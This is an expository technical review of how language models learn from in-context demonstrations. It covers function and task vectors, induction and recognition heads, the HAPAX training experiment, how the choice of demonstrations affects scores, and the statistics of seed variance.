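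Seven Pythia models also have public checkpoints, copies saved during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores first, while the final induction heads never had high function-vector scores during training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but checkpoints can only show which heads come first, not whether the later ones depend on them. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must support the early gains.

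### The same vectors in 36 models

Although the twelve models come from only three families, they did not all respond alike to function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt found that adding the vectors to shuffled-label prompts restored most of the few-shot accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. They suggest that its attention heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions where other models of similar size have 128. That explanation looks doubtful, since the vectors restored most of the accuracy in GPT-2 XL, whose heads have only 64 dimensions.

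Da Silva and colleagues tested vectors on a much wider range of models, up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The overall success rates depended heavily on the search over settings, and they obscure large differences between models. On capitals, GPT-J came close to its best score with just two heads, while the vector for Mistral 7B needed at least 128. In GPT-J, a few heads had large indirect effects on all tasks, but in Llama 3.1 8B the important heads varied by task. Much of the original evidence for function vectors comes from GPT-J, which seems to be an unusually favourable case.

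There were other differences:

- Function vectors did especially poorly in Gemma 2 27B, while the OLMo 2 models did reasonably well.
- Task vectors failed on many tasks in Qwen2 7B but worked on all of them in GPT-J. They also worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more.
- Translation from English into another language was hard to trigger with function vectors in many models, and it usually took 64 or 128 heads. Translation into English worked with fewer.
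- The best layer for injection varied widely, and in some models no layer worked.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, made models easier to steer with function vectors, on average. With task vectors, post-trained models did the same as their base versions or worse in most cases.

Da Silva and colleagues found no explanation in the number of layers and heads, the size of the residual stream, the vocabulary, the type of attention or several other features. The models also differ in training data and optimisation, so comparing existing models could hardly isolate one cause. The study includes a third steering method, DoLa, which aims to make answers more factual and does not use these tasks. It clearly helped the first Llama model, on which its inventors had tested it, but helped little or not at all in most of the other nine.

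The study concludes that all three methods are extremely brittle and rest on flawed assumptions. For function vectors, the results do undermine the assumption that a small set of heads is enough in any model. They don't rank the models by how well they learn from demonstrations, because the study divides each vector's accuracy by the model's own five-shot accuracy. A model that does badly with demonstrations could still rank high if its vector does equally badly.

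### Recognising a task and learning it

A fall in few-shot accuracy does not show whether a model has become worse at identifying the set of possible labels or at working out which label goes with which text. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these abilities task recognition and task learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, they looked for separate attention heads behind each one.

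The study used seven text-classification data sets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. One of the data sets is for sentiment, but most of the others are outside the function-vector suite. The main results are for Llama 3 8B, and the study also tested five other models with up to 34 billion parameters.

The scores rely on how a transformer turns its final state into a prediction. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has its own output vector $u_y$, and the better the final state lines up with $u_y$, the more probable that token is. Let $Y$ be the set of labels, $y^*$ the correct one, and $a$ a head's output at the last token. Let $Pa$ be the part of $a$ that lies in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors. Then

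$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{1}{\lVert Pa \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|-1} \sum_{y \neq y^*} a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)$$

A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally gets a high recognition score but a learning score of zero. A head that raises only the correct label gets a high learning score. The recognition score is a length, which has no sign, so a head that lowers both labels could also score high on it. The scores therefore need to be checked with a test of what the heads do.

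Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of each kind of head, recognition and learning, and recorded accuracy and the share of answers that belong to the label set. Disabling recognition heads cut the share of answers in the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it, since an answer outside the set is always wrong. Disabling learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of answers in the label set by only about 10%, so the model still mostly named a possible label. Guessing at random among the labels would give an average accuracy of about 40% over the seven data sets.

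They also changed the prompts, and the results support the separation between recognition heads and learning heads. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, the model had no mapping to learn, and disabling the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads they had found with the original labels hurt performance much less.

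Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, and learning heads more to the query. GPT-J's ten function-vector heads resemble recognition heads in this respect. Vectors made from recognition heads brought zero-shot classification up to the few-shot level, while those from learning heads helped less. Vectors from learning heads did better on another task, writing a short positive or negative film review.

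This distinction matters most for tasks with few labels, such as sentiment, where a model that only recognises the label set can still score well by guessing.

Yang and colleagues also found that disabling induction heads damages the model in much the same way as disabling recognition heads. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the two sets of heads overlap considerably, so the damage could again come mostly from the shared heads.

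### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin and colleagues tested during training whether a model needs to learn copying first, which disabling heads in a finished model cannot show. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. One had ordinary training, while the other, HAPAX, got no training signal from tokens that it could predict by copying. The study first appeared in November 2025, and the scores below are from its revised version.

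Suppose "Mount Kenya" appears twice in a training passage and each word is one token. The first time, training adjusts the model according to how well it predicted "Kenya". The second time, an induction head could find the earlier "Mount" and copy what came next, so HAPAX leaves this prediction out of the loss. The words stay in the passage, and the model can still use them to predict later ones. The loss is

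$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $U$ contains only the positions $t$ at which the pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$ has not appeared earlier in the passage. This excludes 31.7% of the tokens.

The training did suppress copying. At the end of training, HAPAX was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. To test whether having fewer training signals could explain this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens excluded at random. It continued 93.5% of the repeated sequences correctly, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX at the same step. HAPAX also did much worse on extractive tasks. For example, it scored 19.1% at picking the first item of a three-item list, against 94.9% for the ordinary model.

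On 34 abstractive tasks, with five demonstrations per prompt, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and HAPAX 19.5%. The models generated up to eight tokens, and an output counted as correct only if it began with the whole correct answer, which is stricter than comparing first tokens.

### When no demonstration shows the answer

An abstractive task can still allow copying if it has few possible outputs. The suite's task of naming a musician's instrument has only four, so the correct answer often appears in the demonstrations by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with target-excluded prompts, in which no demonstration's output is the correct answer to the query. The ranking reversed, and the ordinary model scored 15.1% while HAPAX scored 22.1%.

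| Task group | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

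The ordinary model's small lead on standard prompts comes from the three sentence-level tasks (sentiment, news topics and multiple choice). Without them, HAPAX leads in both conditions, 20.4% to 18.8% on standard prompts and 22.5% to 16.1% on target-excluded ones.

Single tasks differ far more than the averages:

| Task | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
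|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| News topic (AG News) | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Multiple choice (CommonsenseQA) | 20.4% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| Person to instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Person to sport | 23.3% | 28.6% | 10.1% | 42.8% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Capitalise a whole word | 78.2% | 59.0% | 78.2% | 59.0% |

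Among the first four tasks, the ordinary model's standard score clearly beats guessing only on sentiment. Guessing would give 20% on multiple choice, which has five options, and 25% on instruments and news topics, which have four each. So the model has mostly learned which labels are possible, as a model with only recognition heads would.

The ordinary model may have learned something about sentiment despite the fall to 2.7%. Sentiment has only two labels, so when the query is a positive review, target exclusion makes all five demonstrations negative. The prompt then fits the rule "always answer negative", and "positive" never appears as a label. Target exclusion therefore removes evidence about the task as well as the chance to copy the right answer, and a model that follows the demonstrations will get every query wrong.

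It can also reveal the answer, since a model that avoids any label it has already seen would get every sentiment query right. HAPAX's training could produce this habit, because its loss never includes a token that has already followed the same preceding token. Besides removing the reward for copying, this teaches the model that such repetitions don't occur. In a few-shot prompt, the template puts the same token before every answer, so a model with this habit would avoid the answers in the demonstrations. On standard sentiment prompts, where five demonstrations usually show both labels, it would avoid both, which may be why HAPAX scored only 17.4% on them.

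Some direct evidence for the habit comes from Şahin and colleagues, who examined the ten heads in each model that attend most strongly to the token an induction head would copy. In HAPAX, six of the ten made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The effect is clearest in a second, larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens. Excluding the target raised HAPAX's sentiment score from 28.8% to 86.7%. The next table compares this pair's target-excluded scores with the scores expected from two kinds of guessing if all labels are equally common. "Guessing by elimination" means choosing at random among the labels that no demonstration shows.

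| Task | Guessing among all labels | Guessing by elimination | Ordinary 2.8B | HAPAX 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 labels) | 50% | 100% | 20.6% | 86.7% |
| News topic (4 labels) | 25% | 81% | 3.4% | 35.9% |
| Multiple choice (5 labels) | 20% | 59% | 14.0% | 44.3% |

HAPAX beats ordinary guessing on all three tasks, but guessing by elimination would score higher without any understanding of the text, so we can't conclude from these scores that HAPAX is better at classifying. The ordinary model scores below ordinary guessing on all three, as we would expect if it tends to repeat the labels in its prompt.

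The better evidence comes from the 12 linguistic and translation tasks, where outputs rarely repeat. The smaller ordinary model averages 13.0% and HAPAX 17.3% on standard prompts, and the target-excluded averages are almost the same as these. HAPAX's lead could also come partly from its tendency not to repeat, if the ordinary model sometimes copies a wrong answer from the demonstrations. Even so, HAPAX produces the correct past tense or English translation, which the prompt does not contain, at least as often as the ordinary model does.

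The results on standard prompts support the claim that abstractive in-context learning can develop when training discourages copying. Copying still appears useful, since the ordinary model does much better on extractive tasks and on the three sentence-level tasks. Target-excluded prompts show how much the ordinary model's scores depend on seeing the answer among the demonstrations. The size of HAPAX's lead on these prompts is harder to interpret, because a model can score higher on some tasks by avoiding labels that appear in the prompt.

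Results from the larger pair support the same main claim. HAPAX scored higher than the ordinary model both on standard prompts (25.2% against 23.0%) and with the target excluded (30.3% against 18.4%). All these averages are low, and on some tasks both models nearly always fail. For example, the smaller models gave the listed antonym 0.7% and 2.2% of the time on standard prompts.

A stricter version of HAPAX also excludes predictions that the model could make by copying a similar token, such as "National" with or without a space before it. This removes 52.5% of the training signal. The 1-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% with the target excluded, both lower than the ordinary model. It still did better on translation, scoring 7.9% against the ordinary model's 4.3%. The lower averages may reflect the loss of useful training signal as well as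 the loss of copying.

Function-vector heads formed in HAPAX too, and disabling them hurt abstractive tasks more than disabling the heads with the highest induction scores. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 128 heads had an induction score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in HAPAX. This counts against the idea that a model needs a burst of induction heads before it can develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture could still hold in a weaker form, where a few induction heads, or weak ones, are enough to help.

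## How the choice of demonstrations changes a score

A model's score on a task can change with the demonstrations in its prompts. Part of this variation is random, but some properties of demonstrations predictably raise or lower scores. These properties can affect few-shot accuracy and the extracted vector differently, so the two need separate measurements.

Hendel and colleagues checked early on whether the choice of demonstrations affects the task vector. They computed 50 vectors for each task from different demonstrations and found that vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks. They concluded that the choice of demonstrations has little influence on the vector.

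That conclusion is a little strong. Two vectors for capitals can be closer to each other than to a translation vector and still differ in how well they work. The demonstrations were also drawn at random from each task's full data, so the test did not cover demonstrations that differ systematically.

Accuracy does vary between draws. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, drew 30 random demonstrations 20 times for each of four text-classification data sets. They extracted vectors with four methods, including function vectors and task vectors, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each draw $Z$, they measured how far the model's predictions with the vector $v(Z)$ were from its predictions with the demonstrations themselves:

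$$d(Z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x, Z) \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x, v(Z)) \big) \Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Draws with a smaller $d(Z)$ tended to give more accurate vectors, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. This suggests that a poor vector has usually lost something that the demonstrations did convey. If bad demonstrations were the main cause of poor vectors, a faithful vector would reproduce the bad predictions those demonstrations led to, and a small $d(Z)$ would not go with high accuracy.

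### Wrong labels

Correct labels in demonstrations mattered surprisingly little on many of the tasks tested by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they gave six language models 16 demonstrations per prompt and replaced the labels with random ones from the task's label set. On up to 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets, performance fell by at most about 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

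Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from texts in the usual way. The models evidently gained more from seeing the possible labels and the typical kind of text than from seeing which label went with which text.

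Demonstrations with random labels can still help because a model has often learned the relation during training. Once the prompt shows that the labels are "positive" and "negative", the model can predict which one fits a glowing review, even if the examples are mislabeled. With two labels, about half of the random labels are also correct by chance. Min and colleagues tested this by making every label incorrect. GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple choice but lost nearly 10% of its performance on classification.

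Shuffled-label prompts in function-vector work can leave a task guessable for the same reason, since a country paired with the wrong capital still shows that the answer should be a capital. But shuffling lowers accuracy much more here than in Min and colleagues' experiments, and GPT-J got only 39.1% of queries right. Part of the gap comes from the filter that Todd and colleagues applied to the queries. The answers also come from the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of labels, and nearly all the shuffled pairs are wrong.

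Min and colleagues' finding also depends on the details of their set-up. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to their paper, gives a counterexample in which small, equally reasonable changes to the experiment made random labels much more harmful.

Wrong labels affect the model's internal states as well as its answers. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) treats demonstrations as a filter that removes information the current task does not need. Without demonstrations, the model's state contains information relevant to many possible tasks. With eight demonstrations, mismatched labels weakened this removal. Leaving labels out of the demonstrations made it stricter, presumably because the prompt then specified a narrower task, though this effect was weaker for tasks with many labels. Mismatched labels and missing labels both lowered accuracy.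 A target-excluded prompt leaves out the label that the query needs, so it may lead the model to discard information it should keep.

None of these results shows how wrong labels affect a function vector. The usual procedure doesn't test this, because Todd and colleagues compute the vector only from correctly labelled prompts.

### More demonstrations

When a prompt contains only one demonstration, the label of that demonstration can affect the score. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With the exception of Mistral, the models did better when the demonstration was labelled "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, than when it had another label.

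Adding demonstrations helps only up to a point. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight, whether the labels were correct or random. They suggest that a model needs only a few examples to pick up the labels, the format and the kind of text, and that more would mainly help it learn how inputs relate to labels. But most of the extracted vectors that Li and colleagues tested kept improving with up to 32 demonstrations.

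Part of the improvement in few-shot accuracy may come from attention heads whose output resembles words that describe the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these lexical task heads. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who trained vectors by gradient descent.) Yang, Li and colleagues find them by converting a head's output directly into token probabilities and looking at the ten most probable tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two heads give "opposite" on antonym prompts, and another gives "cities" on prompts about capitals.

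A head qualifies for a task if, in at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. This threshold is low, and the researchers' choice of words affects which heads qualify, though lists written by language models gave similar results.

Lexical task heads differ from function-vector heads. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of lexical task heads responded to both demonstrations and instructions, whereas function vectors extracted from instructions come mostly from different heads than those extracted from demonstrations.

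Yang and colleagues found more lexical task heads when prompts contained more demonstrations, and the heads' output vectors were longer. On 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of heads or the length of their output vectors correlated positively with accuracy. Accuracy also tends to rise with the number of demonstrations, so this correlation could appear even if the heads did not improve accuracy.

The interventions are better evidence. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, which corrected some of the answers. Similar replacements on zero-shot prompts recovered 10% to 90% of task performance, depending on the task.

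### What a single demonstration contributes

Todd and colleagues average each head's output over 100 prompts, which hides the effect of any one demonstration. Wang and colleagues computed a separate function vector for every prompt instead, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, using 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. To isolate demonstration $i$, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on that demonstration and the query, and extracted a vector $v_i$ from this restricted run. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

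$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each weight was fitted to a position across a whole batch of prompts, so the second demonstration has the same weight in every prompt and the sum cannot adapt to a particular one.

The rebuilt vectors were still very close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation. Vectors from one task resemble each other anyway, so even a poor sum might point in roughly the right direction. Wang and colleagues ran a statistical test against this explanation and report that the additive structure passes it.

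When injected into zero-shot prompts, the rebuilt vectors also recovered most of the accuracy of the originals. Both scores come from the best layer and injection strength, so the comparison does not show how the vectors would perform at one fixed setting. A preliminary check on two tasks with 20 demonstrations gave similar results.

Function-vector heads do not weight all demonstrations equally. On ordinary tasks, they attend more to later demonstrations when Wang and colleagues block information from passing between demonstrations. In the normal model, information from earlier demonstrations can reach later ones, which evens out the attention and, with ten demonstrations, moves its centre about half a position towards the start of the prompt.

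If a vector is roughly a sum, a demonstration that repeats what others already show should change it little. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why extra demonstrations bring smaller and smaller gains. They also suggest that adding many contributions averages out some of the noise from wrong labels, which would help explain the results of Min and colleagues. They present both as possible connections that their experiments do not establish.

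### Demonstrations that fit more than one task

The effect of an extra demonstration depends on whether it helps to separate the intended task from its rivals. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, describe this with Bayes' rule. Let $t^*$ be the intended task and $t$ a rival. Leaving out the terms for the instruction and the query, the odds of the rival after $n$ demonstrations are

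$$\frac{P(t \mid Z)}{P(t^* \mid Z)} = \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi(t^*)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i, y_i \mid t)}{p(x_i, y_i \mid t^*)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of each task before any demonstrations. Suppose the two tasks start out equally likely. If each pair is ten times as probable under the intended task, two pairs cut the odds of the rival to 1 in 100. A pair that is equally probable under both tasks leaves the odds at 1 to 1, and so do eight such pairs.

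To test the effect of ambiguity, Tong and colleagues built two tasks, matching countries with sports and companies with people such as their founders. Each task had ten ambiguous pairs, which fit several plausible rules, and ten identifying pairs, which point more clearly to one. They tested two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters. These are the few-shot accuracies, averaged over five seeds:

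| Task and model | Kind of pair | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 235B | Ambiguous | 0.265 | 0.267 | 0.202 |
| Sports, 235B | Identifying | 0.421 | 0.542 | 0.602 |
| Sports, 30B | Ambiguous | 0.122 | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| Sports, 30B | Identifying | 0.176 | 0.410 | 0.559 |
| People, 235B | Ambiguous | 0.713 | 0.708 | 0.648 |
| People, 235B | Identifying | 0.940 | 0.931 | 0.845 |
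| People, 30B | Ambiguous | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.820 |
| People, 30B | Identifying | 0.908 | 0.950 | 0.990 |

On the sports task, adding identifying pairs helps a lot and adding ambiguous pairs hardly helps, as the formula predicts. Tong and colleagues say that the gap between the two kinds generally widens with more demonstrations, but on the people task it stays about the same for the smaller model and narrows slightly for the larger one. The larger model gets worse with eight identifying pairs, which the formula does not explain. There are only ten pairs of each kind, so any two prompts with eight pairs of the same kind share at least six, and the results could depend heavily on a few pairs.

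Function-vector heads can partly compensate for ambiguous demonstrations by attending more to clear ones. Wang and colleagues made prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. For example, "cut → cut" fits both the past tense and copying the input, while "go → went" fits only the past tense. In one test, three of the ten demonstrations were clear, so an equal share of the attention would have been 30%. They received 61% in the normal model, but only 32% when the demonstrations could not exchange information. In other tests, clear demonstrations received somewhat more attention than ambiguous ones even without this exchange, but the difference was larger in the normal model.

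The exchange could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the information they collect there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking each from either the normal run or the isolated run. Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy of the resulting vector, where $a$ is 1 if the attention comes from the normal run and 0 if it comes from the isolated run, and $b$ is the same for the information. The contribution of attention is then its average benefit with and without the other change:

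$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The vector improves mainly because the heads attend to more useful demonstrations. This change in attention usually contributed more than the information did, and its contribution was more consistently positive.

The compensation can fail. Yang and colleagues noticed this prompt in a task that asks for the maker of a product:

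> Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:

North Korea is both the producer and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile, so a demonstration pairing the two fits either task. With this misleading pair in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered "America" instead of the correct producer, "Dodge". Across many products, prompts with the pair activated fewer lexical task heads for "producer", and less strongly, while heads for "country" became more active. The researchers found the same pattern in a task with lists of numbers. They call these analyses exploratory, and the results don't prove that the competing heads caused the wrong answers.

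A pair like this probably does little harm to a standard function vector, because it is only one of the 1,000 demonstrations in the average (100 prompts of ten each). But it could be half the evidence in a prompt that tests few-shot accuracy with two demonstrations.

### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A correct demonstration can still make a model worse at the task. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this for sentiment classification in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, using 32 demonstrations from SST-2. They edited inputs to change their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but changing "can" to "can't" makes it negative. They left the test queries unchanged. Every demonstration and query included an instruction identifying the task as sentiment analysis.

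Replacing all the demonstrations with edited ones cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%, averaged over 100 seeds. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. In a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced the inputs with neutral facts, such as a sentence about the sun rising in the east, and accuracy fell only slightly. Having fewer useful examples therefore does not by itself explain the larger drops.

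They attribute this to the model treating reversal as part of the rule. The demonstrations again fit two tasks. If a sentence containing "wonderful" is labeled "negative" because of an earlier "can't", the pair fits both "judge the sentiment" and "give the opposite of the strongest word". On a query without a negation, the two rules give opposite answers. The instruction should have ruled out the wrong rule, but it evidently did not in the smaller models.

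The effect is smaller when the edits leave the answer unchanged. In a set of logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight demonstrations and reordered the premises, without changing the reasoning or the answer. These are results for the hardest puzzles:

| Model | No demonstrations | Original demonstrations | All demonstrations edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
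| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B scores slightly lower with edited demonstrations than with no demonstrations. Gemma 4 31B scores slightly lower even with the original demonstrations than with none, although this difference of 1.4 points over five runs may be due to chance.

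Qiu and colleagues measured only few-shot accuracy, so they did not test whether a function vector from the edited reviews would contain the reversed rule, the intended one or a mixture. The answer would matter for the suites because a model could pass the few-shot check on edited queries while its vector failed on ordinary ones.

### Fewer distinct inputs and outputs

Demonstrations that resemble one another can make a task look easier than it is. Repeated outputs let the model copy answers, and outputs can repeat often even when a task has many possible ones. Şahin and colleagues point out that capitalising the second letter of a word has 27 different outputs in their data, but the four most common make up 59.7% of the examples.

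Repeated inputs may raise few-shot accuracy while switching the function vector to another task. The evidence comes from the month-shifting experiment in a 2026 forum post. The experimenters gave Llama-3.2-3B demonstrations of moving forward by $k$ months. With $k = 3$, March becomes June and November becomes February. Each of the twelve tasks, from $k = 0$ to $k = 11$, has its own function vector. The experimenters extracted all twelve vectors six times, drawing the input months from a different set each time. They kept the number of demonstrations the same, so smaller sets meant more repetition within each prompt.

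When they read the model's answers after injection, they noticed that many of the vectors made it name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the value of $k$. To measure this, they defined a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{intended answers} - \text{answers that name a neighbouring month}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Suppose the task is to move forward by four months and the query is February. "June" counts as intended, "January" and "March" count as neighbours, and any other month counts as neither. The margin is the share of intended answers minus the share of neighbours, so 60 intended answers, 25 neighbours and 15 others would give +0.35. It ranges from +1, when every answer is intended, to −1, when every answer is a neighbour. The experimenters left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the intended answer is the query month or one of its neighbours, and averaged the margin over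 the other nine.

| Input months | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

On the hardest shift, all the smaller sets gave better few-shot accuracy than the full year, and the six-month sets did best. Copying whole pairs does not explain this, because accuracy did not drop when the query month was absent from the demonstrations. Yet the margin fell from +0.35 to −0.94. With the September-to-December vectors, 95% of the answers were neighbouring months and only about 1% were the intended answer.

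Two common checks missed the failure. One compares vectors from separate halves of the prompts, with 50 prompts in each half. The cosine similarity was 0.980 for the full year and between 0.991 and 0.993 for the smaller sets, so the failed vectors looked slightly more reliable. One would expect this if prompts with fewer months resemble each other more.

The other check is whether injection raises accuracy, and even in the worst case it rose from 0.08 to 0.26. Without a vector, the model repeats the query month, which is correct only for a shift of 0, or one task in twelve. The average after injection includes shifts of 0, 1 and 11, which the margin leaves out. If the vectors for these three shifts were always right and the other nine always wrong, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25. If each vector produced one of the two neighbouring months at random, the average would be 0.08 again,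 because the answer would be right half the time for shifts of 1 and 11 and never for the rest. So the vectors for these three shifts must do something close to their own tasks, which raises the average even though the other vectors fail.

Poor injection settings do not seem to have caused the failures. The experimenters varied the layer and strength for the failed vectors, and none of the 672 combinations they tried gave a positive margin.

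They suggest that a few distinct months do not determine the task, so the vector encodes a familiar, similar task instead. But ambiguity in the earlier sense cannot be the whole explanation. No demonstration of a five-month shift fits the rule "name a neighbouring month", and the model infers the right shift when it has the demonstrations. A shared component makes up 80 to 95% of the vectors for different shifts, and the number of months adds only a small correction. Another possibility is that repetitive prompts weaken this correction in the function-vector heads, while the model gets the number from the demonstrations by another route.

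The experiment covers only function vectors, in one model and on one family of tasks. Task vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues had negative margins even with all twelve months, so they could not show an effect of variety. The design also confounds repetition with closeness, because all four sets with negative margins consist of consecutive months. Testing a set such as January, April, July and October, which has as few distinct inputs but no neighbouring months, could show which of the two changes the vector.

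## How much a score varies with the random seed

A computer draws "random" demonstrations with a formula, and the seed is the number that starts the formula. The same seed always gives the same draws, which lets other researchers repeat an experiment. Running the experiment with several seeds changes the draws and shows how much the score depends on chance, but only for the parts of the experiment that the seed controls. Those parts differ between papers.

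In research on these tasks, a seed can fix:

- which demonstrations go into each prompt
- the order of the demonstrations
- which pairs the researchers use to extract a vector and which they keep for testing
- a training run, including the model's starting weights

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, drew new demonstrations for each seed but kept the test set fixed. *PULSE* (2026), which presents a method for choosing demonstrations, also kept the test set fixed, and redrew the data the method learns from for each seed. In *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025), the five seeds changed only any subsampling of the data and the resampling behind the confidence intervals, so a small spread over those seeds would not show that the choice of demonstrations hardly matters.

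### What the number after "±" means

Todd and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 19.7 ± 5.9% for GPT-J with a past-tense vector. The 5.9 is the standard deviation over five seeds, which measures how far a single seed's score typically lies from the mean. Şahin and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.4 ± 4.6% on country currencies for their ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. The 4.6 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. It reflects only the limited number of test items, because the model, its training seed and the drawn demonstrations stay the same.

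The first figure can also be turned into a 95% interval. With $S$ seeds, mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}} = 19.7 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{5.9}{\sqrt{5}} = 19.7 \pm 7.3$$

The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for five seeds, larger than the usual 1.96, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The mean could plausibly be anywhere from 12.4% to 27.0%. This range assumes the seeds are independent, which is only roughly true because they all draw from the same few hundred verbs.

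The second figure reveals how many items the test had. For an accuracy $p$ and a half-width $h$,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{h^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.054 \times 0.946}{0.046^2} \approx 93$$

Şahin and colleagues list 93 items for this task, out of 197 countries. They dropped items whose answers need more than eight tokens. An accuracy of 5.4% means the model got five of the 93 right. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is unreliable with so few correct answers. It gives 0.8% to 10.0%, while Wilson's formula, which works better near zero, gives 2.3% to 12.0%.

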